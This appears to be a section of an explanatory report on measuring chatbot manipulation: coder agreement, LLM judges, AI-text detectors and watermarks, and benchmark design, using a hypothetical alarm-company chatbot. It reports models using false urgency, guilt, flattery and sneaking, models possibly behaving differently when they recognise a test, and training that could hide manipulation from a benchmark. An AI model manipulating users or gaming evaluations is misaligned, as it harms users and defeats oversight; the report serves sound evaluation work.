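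## How reliably techniques and machine origin can be detected

People often disagree about which technique a chatbot's reply uses, and automatic judges do worse on real conversations than on clear examples. Software is much better at recognising long, unedited machine text, but it does poorly on short messages and on text that people and machines wrote together.

### The lists in use

Researchers have drawn up different lists of techniques for different kinds of text. SemEval 2023 Task 3, a public competition for language software, used a list of 23 techniques to label paragraphs of news articles. The techniques include appeals to fear, flag-waving and whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults).

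Akbulut and colleagues use eight cues, which they chose for chatbot conversations after consulting outside experts. These are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming an out-group, social pressure, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and sowing doubt about the user's own perception.

DISARM's chatbot takes its 17 tactics and five hidden incentives from PUPPET, a list by Shen and colleagues. PUPPET groups the tactics by whether they work on emotions, social norms or attention, and records the incentive separately. DarkBench, a test for manipulative chatbot behaviour, has six categories. Five of these are the techniques in AI Watchdog's trial, including flattery, harmful advice and slipping in a new subject ("sneaking"). The sixth is trying to keep the user talking.

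Suppose the alarm company's chatbot writes, "You're clearly a careful parent, so book today. Only two places are left." Coders would probably label this message differently under each list.

| List | Probable labels |
| --- | --- |
| SemEval 2023 Task 3 | Appeal to time, for "book today" |
| Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues | False urgency or scarcity |
| PUPPET | Flattery and scarcity, with commercial influence as the possible incentive |
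| DarkBench, as AI Watchdog applies it | Flattery, plus harmful advice if the number of places is false |

If the chatbot had written only the compliment, its reply would count as manipulative under two of the lists but not under the other two. A model that scores 9% on one list may therefore be no better than a model that scores 15% on another.

### Writing a rule that includes context

Akbulut and colleagues' definition of "false urgency or scarcity" covers any pressure that comes from stressing a short deadline or limited supply, so a coder who followed it literally would flag a true warning that a council grant ends at midnight. Their definition of an appeal to fear does require an exaggerated or invented danger, so the coder has to know how great the real danger is.

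A coding rule can solve this problem by giving coders the relevant facts along with the text. A rule for scarcity might read:

1. Read the whole conversation up to the reply, the chatbot's instructions and the company's booking list.
2. Mark any words that tell the customer that places, stock or time are running out.
3. Record "unfair" if the chatbot had no good basis for the claim, "fair" if it did, and "can't tell" if the records don't settle it.

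The rule should come with examples, including a statement that resembles a violation but isn't one. "We're usually busy in spring" is fair if the booking records confirm it, even though it may hurry the customer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had two coders check 150 replies from their trial, showing the coders only the user's last message and the reply. Both coders confirmed all 12 cases of harmful advice in the sample, but one confirmed only five of the eight cases of sneaking. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a coder can't tell whether a subject is new without seeing the earlier conversation.

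### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders read the same 100 replies, each flags 20 as manipulative, and they give the same verdict on 80. That sounds like good agreement. But if each had flagged 20 replies at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because most replies would have escaped both of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

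In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. The low value in the example reflects a real problem, since both coders flagged only 10 of the 30 replies that at least one of them flagged. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and also works for ratings and for more than two coders.

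Smith and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether DISARM could be used to label a chatbot's replies from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from .352 to .486. A language model instructed to assign the same labels barely agreed with them (.010 to .106), so the researchers based the warnings in their trial on the chatbot's own plan.

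Two trained coders did about as well on Shen and colleagues' conversations, choosing the same tactic for 55% of 98 replies, with an alpha of .47. They agreed much more closely (.80) when they rated how far the chatbot had pursued its hidden incentive, although they rated only 17 conversations. It may be easier to judge what a chatbot is pursuing over a whole conversation than to name the tactic in one reply.

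AI Watchdog's two coders had a kappa of .78 on whether a reply contained a technique. They had only five categories, and the researchers had scripted the techniques to be fairly distinct. Smith and colleagues had 17 tactics and made their chatbot subtler after early users found it too obvious. Coders can therefore agree well on manipulation, but probably not with a long list of tactics and a subtle chatbot.

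### Testing an automatic judge

Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's replies. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on 499 replies from 271 conversations. Crowd workers provided 5,401 labels, and experts and the research team added more.

The judge caught 93.8% of the cues in clear examples labelled by professors who study manipulation, and 92.8% of its flags were right. The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set, the judge matched human labels only 57.3% of the time, and 69.9% of its flags were right.

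Experts also labelled a few of the hard replies. They agreed weakly with the judge (alpha = .15) and slightly less than chance with laypeople (alpha = −.046). Akbulut and colleagues think the judge may have captured a more stable idea of the cues than laypeople have. That is possible, but an alpha of .15 is weak support for it.

Neither set is typical of ordinary conversation, because one contained clear cases and the other left out obvious negatives, which makes agreement harder. The judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is probably in between, but measuring it would require labeling a random sample of them. The researchers validated the judge only on conversations about public policy, and sensibly didn't use it for their experiments on health and finance.

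AI Watchdog's classifier was less accurate in the trial than in the test used to select it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested nine models on 90 replies each and picked the one that best matched their script. It detected 28 of the 30 scripted techniques and wrongly flagged five of the other 60 replies, or 8%. In the trial, it detected about 87% of the scripted techniques but flagged about 25% of the other replies. Human coders found a technique in only 2% of the unscripted replies they checked, so most of these flags were false. Some decline was likely, because the top score among nine models on a small test is partly due to luck, and real users say things that testers don't expect.

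### Subtle persuasion

*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several language models detect the persuasion techniques on the SemEval list in synthetic text, as part of a system called BRIES. It measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of techniques caught with the share of flags that are correct. The models generally recognised appeals to authority and fear, but often scored below .20 on red herrings (irrelevant distractions) and attacks on someone's reputation.

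The wording of the instructions strongly affected the scores. Adding a description of each technique raised one small model's score for whataboutism from .11 to .70, but lowered another model's score for false dilemmas from 1.00 to .53. These models are now old, and current ones may well do better, but researchers should still check that their results hold when they reword the judge's instructions.

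Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, examined whether persuasion is harder to detect when a machine writes it. They had four models rewrite persuasive texts by people, then look for persuasion in both the originals and the rewrites. Detection scores fell by 0.7% on average when a model had only paraphrased the text, rose by 5% when it had made the text more persuasive, and fell by 20% when it had made the persuasion more subtle. The pattern was the same in six languages.

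How a text persuades therefore mattered much more than whether a machine wrote it. Human checkers found nearly all of a sample of the machine texts persuasive, so the subtle versions weren't simply harmless. But the models were tested on detecting persuasion of any kind, including fair appeals, and manipulation is probably harder to detect. Fan and colleagues cite this study and *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), a paper on hidden intentions in language models, as evidence that subtle cues remain hard to recognise.

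People also find subtle persuasion harder to detect. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who noticed bias correctly identified the promoted books less often when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent (68%, down from 80%).

Detecting a technique also doesn't establish that it worked. Shen and colleagues applied nine measures from earlier research to 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how much people's beliefs had changed. Eight were essentially unrelated to the change. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A regulator who objects to the techniques themselves can still use a detector, but it won't predict how much harm a chatbot does.

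### What a judge's errors do to a measured rate

Suppose a judge catches 80% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 replies from each of two models.

| | Model with a true rate of 9% | Model with a true rate of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative replies flagged | 72 of 90 | 240 of 300 |
| Sound replies flagged | 91 of 910 | 70 of 700 |
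| Measured rate | 16% | 31% |
| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 77% |

The second model's measured rate of manipulative replies is almost exactly right, because the judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. The first model's measured rate is nearly twice its true rate. Its sound replies greatly outnumber its manipulative ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. As a result, the second model appears only twice as manipulative as the first, when it is more than three times as manipulative.

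If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first model, this is (16.3% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 9%. For the second, it is (31% − 10%) ÷ 70%, or 30%.

The formula can also show that an assumed error rate is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues' judge flagged 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use the cues and 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 10%, the 8.8% would correct to −1.7%, which is impossible, so the true false-alarm rate must be lower. The judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was helping someone decide. That suggests a false-alarm rate of at most 1.9% on neutral replies, though one-sided advocacy may well cause more false alarms.

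If the judge catches 80% of cues and has a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, the two corrected figures are about 36% and 9%. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, they are about 34% and 5%. The higher false-alarm rate barely changes the first figure but nearly halves the second. A tester who wants to show that a model is rarely manipulative therefore needs a very good estimate of the false-alarm rate. To get one, people must check a random sample of the replies the judge did not flag as well as those it did.

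The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. Suppose a third model has a true rate of 30% but manipulates so subtly that the judge catches only 40% of its manipulative replies. Its measured rate would be 19%, and the correction would lower that to 13%. A developer who trained a model against this judge might end up with one that manipulates just as often but less obviously.

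### Recognising machine text

Most people are poor at recognising AI text, as the unlabelled messages in the American policy trial showed. Practice seems to help a great deal. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles. A short lesson may not be enough, since people who played Fan and colleagues' game about how models learn did not rate themselves significantly better at telling a machine from a person.

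Text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, have improved. The one OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that the best commercial detector made almost no errors of either kind on longer passages. Such results can quickly become outdated, because new models write differently and other software rewrites AI text to get past detectors.

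A detector with a low average error rate can still have a high one for a particular group. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors had treated simple English as a sign of AI writing, and when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%. Newer detectors may have fixed this, but buyers should ask for error rates on the people whose writing they will check.

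A watermark avoids that bias because it is a pattern deliberately added to the text as the model generates it. In one common design, a secret key marks about half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the model chooses those words more often. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. If 65% of the words in watermarked text are favoured, a 200-word passage contains about 130 of them, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary passages of that length would reach 130 by chance.

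If a person then rewrites half of the passage, the expected count drops to about 115, which about one in 50 ordinary passages would reach. Watermarks are even harder to detect in short messages. About eight of the 12 words in "Only two places left, and your family will pay if you wait" would be favoured, and nearly one in five ordinary sentences of that length would have as many. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out. A detected watermark is therefore good evidence that a machine wrote much of a long text, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person did.

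Content credentials can give more detail about a file's origin, and their signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since it was signed. But the record is attached to the file, so it usually disappears when someone copies the words into an email or takes a screenshot. Content credentials are therefore more useful for a news photograph than for a sales message.

Mixed authorship is a problem for all these methods because there may be no single right answer about who wrote a text. If a customer has an AI write up a complaint, a style-based detector might correctly flag the wording as machine-generated, and a reader might wrongly conclude that no customer was complaining.

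### Which errors matter for which use

False alarms are the main difficulty for live warnings. AI Watchdog's trial deliberately included a lot of manipulation, with techniques in 10 of every 28 replies. If only 2% of a chatbot's replies were manipulative, the same classifier would give about 17 correct warnings and 240 false ones in every 1,000 replies. People would soon learn to ignore the warnings or distrust good advice. A designer could set a higher threshold for warnings and accept more misses, as long as users understand that the absence of a warning doesn't prove the chatbot is honest.

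When testers compare models, false positives and false negatives are tolerable if their rates are known and similar for every model. An unnoticed difference in these rates distorts the comparison more, for example when a judge misses more of one model's techniques because its style is subtler. Testers should therefore validate the judge separately on each model and report corrected rates alongside the measured ones.

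A consumer authority looking for illegal sales practices can start with a judge that misses few of them, even if many of its flags are wrong, because an investigator will read the flagged replies and demand the booking list. The authority can't fine anyone on a judge's label alone, because it first has to rule out a false alarm.

Accusing someone of passing off AI text as their own calls for caution, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 honest writers, and they may have no way to prove their innocence. Drafts and an interview with the writer are better evidence. A platform that uses the same detector only to decide which accounts to examine for coordination can accept more false alarms, provided it doesn't suspend anyone based on the detector alone.

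For long, unedited text, software can now identify machine origin more reliably than it can identify an unfair technique. This is an advantage of judging by origin, but it helps least when a customer is reading a single line in a chat window. The company already knows whether its chatbot wrote the line and can be required to disclose it. If the line says that only a few places are left, someone still has to count them to find out whether it is fair.

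## How to build and read a benchmark of manipulative behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and its results mean little to a reader who doesn't know how the testers set up those tasks. In tests by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues in 1.9% to 64.5% of its replies, depending on its instructions and on whether it was talking to a person or to another model playing a person.

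### Choosing the threat

A tester has to decide which failures to test for. An alarm company might tell its chatbot to frighten customers. It might only tell the chatbot to sell the premium alarm, and the chatbot might start using false deadlines on its own. Or a customer might ask for neutral advice, and the chatbot might try to make them feel guilty without anyone having told it to.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with real people about public policy. The model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. The goal-only instructions also forbade it to invent information or deceive anyone, so a company that left out that rule might see a rate above 8.8%.

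Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks for AI agents. They varied whether the instructions demanded honesty or allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was. The instructions and binding incentives influenced manipulation most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while task difficulty had the most influence when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact.

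The researchers also ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model that rarely manipulates in a negotiation may therefore do so often elsewhere.

A ranking of only six models is noisy, but a larger comparison also found little agreement between tests. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation was 0.25. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed fairly well with each other (0.56), but the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed (0.03).

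A low score on a manipulation test doesn't prove that a model is unable to manipulate, because the model may have refused the task. In MakeMeSay, a model has to get its partner to say a secret codeword without the partner noticing the attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game and scored zero, although it was among the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests. Some refusals are harder to see. In a test that asks for a paragraph in support of a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, a simulated reader accepted it 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models, though the claims it agreed to support may have been easier to believe.

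A tester can avoid the problem by scoring attempts instead of success. This suits a study of propensity, because an attempt counts even if it persuades nobody. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues' summary of the results, models differ widely in whether they attempt persuasion, and they often attempt it on harmful topics that they would refuse to help with directly.

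A model's willingness to start a harmful task is also separate from its conduct during the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, present PersuSafety, a test with 472 harmful persuasion tasks, such as scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. A judge model scored conversations for 15 unethical strategies. Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most harmful tasks, but it used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a gap in its safety training. However, they scored only the tasks that each model accepted, so the models' scores come from different sets of tasks, which weakens the comparison between them.

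The results on the neutral tasks are more worrying for ordinary businesses. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had information about its target's emotional weaknesses, its scores on a scale from 0 to 2 rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. All eight models tested are now old, but the result is a good reason for testers to include a version of each task in which the model has a customer's personal details.

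### Fixed prompts, simulated users and real people

The simplest tests send a model one fixed prompt and judge the reply. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour. On average, the judges found the targeted behaviour in 48% of replies. The most common kind, at 79%, was "sneaking", which here means changing the meaning of a text the model was asked to summarise or rephrase. Sycophancy was the rarest, at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate (30%), while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest (61%).

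The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% figure is weak evidence about everyday use. One of the six categories also covers willingness to produce harmful content, such as a misleading story the user requested, which need not manipulate the user. The averages can also hide large differences. GPT-4o scored 55% and Mixtral 8x7B scored 56%, but GPT-4o favoured its maker's products in 63% of the relevant replies and Mixtral in only 8%, a difference that would matter to a shopper.

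A test that stopped after one reply would miss much of the emotional pressure that builds up over a conversation. *CogManip* (2026) traces manipulation strategies through four-turn conversations. Invented evidence and faked authority were most common in the middle, while emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent came mainly near the end.

Many testers therefore have a second model play the user. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They scored the conversations on 809 criteria, most of which concern matters other than manipulation, such as learning, health advice and creativity. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour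 in 53.1%.

The models differed most in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 68.4% of tests and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 29.8%. The individual criteria are more useful than these totals for judging manipulation. The models avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of the relevant conversations, but avoided prompting the user to keep talking in only 1.7%.

These failure rates were measured under stress, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading them as everyday frequencies. In a sample of the conversations, experts judged that 71% of the simulated users had put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Some of the criteria may also be faulty. All ten models failed every test on one set of seven criteria about intruding on users' plans, and the researchers want to check the criteria and the judge before they attribute the failures to the models.

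Akbulut and colleagues ran the same kind of policy conversation with simulated users and with real ones, which showed how much simulating the user can change the result.

| Gemini 3 Pro's instructions | Replies with cues, real people | Replies with cues, simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursue a covert goal using manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

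Both rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real ones. But the explicit order roughly tripled the rate with either kind of user, so simulation may be good enough for comparing two sets of instructions even when it exaggerates how often a model manipulates. It is less clear whether simulation is good enough for comparing two models, since Akbulut and colleagues tested only one.

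Poonsiriwong and colleagues used scripted techniques with real people in the AI Watchdog trial. Scripting guarantees that every participant meets the same techniques, which helps when testing a warning. This design can't measure a model's propensity to manipulate, because the researchers decided in advance when the model would do it.

### Subject, country and control group

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Everyone gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, and the rest read cards that favoured one side.

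Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. At the end, the researchers told them which parts were invented.

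The researchers counted people as changing sides if they crossed the middle of the scale towards the side the chatbot or cards favoured. People who started neutral or on that side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Read cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot with orders to manipulate |
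| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
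| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had by far the most influence on financial choices. In the health studies, the goal-only chatbot strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Participants in those studies found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about health made it less engaging to talk to.

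The control group is also part of the explanation. The health cards were written as reviews from other users and changed people's views more than the finance or policy cards did, so an equally persuasive chatbot would look weaker by comparison. Testers could add a second control group that reads a neutral fact sheet, to show the effect of the slanted material by itself.

Results differed between at least two countries for every outcome in every subject. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while nine of the 14 comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay, even though fewer of them strengthened their views.

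Culture may not fully explain the difference. The Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while the British participants discussed school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The funds on offer also differed. Researchers would have to use the same topics everywhere to find out how much depends on the country. Either way, results from one country don't reliably predict results in another.

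### More cues, much the same effect

The policy studies allow the most useful comparison because Akbulut and colleagues measured both cues and outcomes in them. Instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but no outcome differed significantly between the two versions of the chatbot. The share of people who changed sides was 3 percentage points higher with the instructions, with a 95% confidence interval, based on the paper's counts, from about 3 points lower to 9 points higher. The extra cues may have had some effect, but it was far smaller than the increase in cues.

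Outside public policy, orders to manipulate did lead significantly more people to strengthen their view in the finance studies and to change sides in the health studies. But the researchers counted cues only in public policy, where they had checked their LLM judge, so nobody knows whether extra cues caused those differences. Another possible explanation is that the orders made the model more insistent or more willing to discuss health.

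Akbulut and colleagues then looked at individual cues in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour. Attacks on an out-group, and attempts to cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user, correlated with more change in belief. The model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so the result doesn't show that guilt appeals backfire.

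Chance is another possible explanation. Eight cues and four outcomes make 32 pairs, and even if none were truly related, one or two would probably pass the usual threshold for significance. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for this, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. To learn what a guilt appeal does, researchers would have to add one to randomly chosen conversations and keep everything else the same.

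The choice of cues also limits what a benchmark can show. Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues don't include false authority, but *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports a study of 120 people in which appeals to authority had the largest effect and the slowest recovery.

Judging persuasion by its techniques has limits, because counting manipulative cues doesn't measure their effect. A rule that halved the number of guilt appeals might leave people's opinions just as easy to shift. Much of what persuades people may be factual claims, true and false, which a list of emotional tricks doesn't cover.

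A benchmark needs both a count of manipulative techniques and a measure of belief change. The count measures process harm, even though it doesn't show whether the techniques worked. Consumer authorities can already penalise a false deadline without showing that it worked. A measure of belief change gives the same score to a model that changes minds with good evidence and one that does so with threats.

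### What developers publish

Of the large developers, Google DeepMind has described its methods in the most detail. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assessed before release, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes the studies by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for this testing. The company released some of the results with the model. The later paper added the cue counts and the detailed results by subject and country, which readers needed in order to see that cues and effects diverge.

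xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation, which it treats as a dangerous capability alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI introduced MakeMeSay and a second game, MakeMePay, in its reports on its own models, including the one for o1 in 2024. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of a target with $100. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran it on newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time. Anthropic tested its models' arguments on human readers in 2024, which measured how persuasive they were rather than how they persuaded.

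These results can't be combined into a ranking of companies because they measure different things: a donation from a simulated target, a change in a reader's opinion, and the share of replies with cues. A comparison of the public tests shows the same problem.

| Test | Who the model talks to | What the testers score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DarkBench | Nobody; one fixed prompt | Share of replies with one of six behaviours |
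| PersuSafety | A simulated target | Refusals, and use of 15 strategies |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | A simulated target | Whether the model attempts persuasion |
| ImpactBench | A simulated user | 809 good and bad behaviours |
| MakeMePay | A simulated target | Dollars donated |
| Akbulut and colleagues' studies | Real people | Cues, beliefs and decisions |

A developer's report is far more useful if it includes the model's exact instructions, the rate for each cue, what the control group did and the results for earlier models. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. They also recommend showing how closely the scores follow general ability, because five of their eight reliable tests largely ranked the more capable models higher. Developers, unlike outsiders, can also test a model before its final safety training to measure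 what it could do if it did not refuse.

### A source-blind benchmark

None of the tests in the table includes human persuaders. A reader who learns that a chatbot used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies can't tell whether an ordinary salesperson would use them more or less often. A benchmark could answer that by collecting conversations with human and AI persuaders under the same conditions and not telling the judges which persuader was which. For the alarm company, it might work as follows.

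1. **Give everyone the same brief.** Experienced salespeople and the models receive the same product facts, the same booking list and the same commission on the premium alarm. In half of the conversations the premium alarm suits the customer's home, and in the other half a cheaper one would do.
2. **Assign customers at random.** Each customer has a text conversation with one seller, after hearing that it may be a person or an AI. A control group reads a neutral fact sheet instead.
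3. **Hide the origin.** An assistant who takes no part in the judging removes names, timestamps and formatting that would give the writer away.
4. **Apply one coding rule.** The judges see the conversation, the product facts and the booking list, and mark each reply that uses a listed technique unfairly.
5. **Reveal the origin and check what depended on it.** The judges leave claims about the speaker, such as "as a father of two", until this step.

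It is hard to hide from judges whether a message came from an AI or a human. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per message and the human debaters wrote 54, so judges would soon learn to tell them apart. Testers could set a common limit on length and speed in some conversations, but they would still need others without the limit, because speed and volume are part of how a real chatbot sells. It would be unwise to have a model rewrite all the messages in one style, since this could add or remove the techniques the judges are looking for.

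The judges should also guess who wrote each transcript. If they guess well, the blinding has failed, and the testers should check whether this affected the scores by showing other judges copies of the same transcript, each randomly labelled "salesperson" or "AI". Any difference in the number of flags must then come from the label.

Message length also affects how the rates compare. Suppose a salesperson and a chatbot both use an unfair technique in 10% of their messages. If the salesperson averages 54 words a message and the chatbot 294, the salesperson uses one about every 540 words and the chatbot about every 2,940. The testers should therefore report the rate both per message and per 1,000 words. They should also report it per conversation, because a customer experiences the whole conversation.

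The benchmark would give four separate scores:

- **cue rate**, the share of messages that use a technique unfairly;
- **accuracy**, the share of checkable claims that are true, along with the number of claims;
- **concealed aims**, the share of conversations in which the seller hides the commission when the customer asks about it directly;
- **belief change**, the rise in willingness to buy compared with the control group.

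An overall score would let a good result for one technique cancel a bad one for another. A seller who lies about the commission shouldn't get an average score just because they never use guilt.

### Reading the scores

Suppose the benchmark gives these results for two models and a group of salespeople. All the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Salespeople |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue rate (per message) | 4% | 24% | 15% |
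| Accurate claims | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Hid the commission when asked | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Rise in willingness to buy | 10 points | 10 points | 8 points |

A test that measured only belief change would not distinguish the two models. If about 1,100 people talked to each one, and individual changes varied as much as in the DISARM trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average belief change would extend about 2 points either side of the estimate. The testers could then say with some confidence that the models are about equally persuasive.

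However, if each conversation has eight messages from the seller and techniques appear independently from one message to the next, about 28% of model A's customers would meet at least one unfair technique, compared with about 89% of model B's. Among a million customers, that is a difference of roughly 600,000 people. In practice, techniques tend to cluster in certain conversations, so the testers should count the affected customers directly instead of relying on this calculation.

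The company could switch from model B to model A without losing sales, so it could not defend model B's behaviour as necessary for sales. A consumer authority would also have reason to look at the salespeople, who use unfair techniques nearly four times as often as model A and hide their commission twice as often. If the origin had been revealed from the start, the authority might have investigated only the chatbots.

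Model B's techniques may have an effect even if the two models are equally persuasive. Model B might argue less well than model A and make up for it with pressure. To check, the testers could run model B again with instructions to avoid the techniques. If the rise fell to 6 points, the techniques were probably helping it sell.

The testers still shouldn't conclude that model A is not manipulative. It persuades as many people as model B does, including some who would be better off with the cheaper alarm, so the testers should report belief change separately for that group. If model A is as persuasive when the premium alarm is a bad choice as when it is a good one, it may be using a technique that the coding rule misses, such as leaving out the cheaper alarm. If its accuracy were 70% instead of 95%, its low cue rate would not be very reassuring.

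### How the benchmark could fail

Developers will train their models to do well on any test that matters to them. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train manipulative behaviour out of models. That could improve the models, but the same prompts would then mainly measure how well the training had worked on them. Suppose model B's developer trains it against the list of techniques, and its cue rate falls from 24% to 3%. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped writing "only two places left" and started steering customers away from questions about price.

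Testers can make the benchmark harder to game by keeping some of the tasks and techniques secret and replacing them regularly. The judges should also have space to describe anything unfair that isn't on the list. If a model's cue rate falls sharply while it sells just as many unsuitable alarms, the testers should look for a new technique before concluding that the model has become less manipulative.

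A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users convincing and searched the transcripts for leaked instructions, but they still couldn't tell how far the models knew they were being tested. They point out that this knowledge can distort results in either direction, because some models misbehave even when they know they are in a test, as though playing a part. A tester can run the same task with and without realistic details, such as typing errors and an actual product page, to see whether the cue rate changes. Records of real conversations that customers have agreed to share would be an even better check.

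Simulated customers are faster and cheaper to use than real ones, and they seem tolerable for rough rankings. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the simulated target in two of their tests with a different model, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But a simulated customer's change of mind is no evidence that a person would change hers, and the doubled cue rates for Gemini 3 Pro show that a model's behaviour depends on its conversation partner. A sensible compromise is to use simulation to find the worrying cases, then test those with people.

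Finally, a benchmark's results in one country can't be assumed to hold in others. The PersuSafety conversations were all in English, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that norms of persuasion vary between cultures. An appeal to family duty that strikes a British judge as a guilt trip may be ordinary politeness elsewhere, so the judges should include people from the customer's country. The testers should use the same alarm, brief and commission everywhere. They should also publish each country's scores separately, because an average of 10 points would be misleading if a model raised willingness to buy by 18 points in one country and 2 in another.
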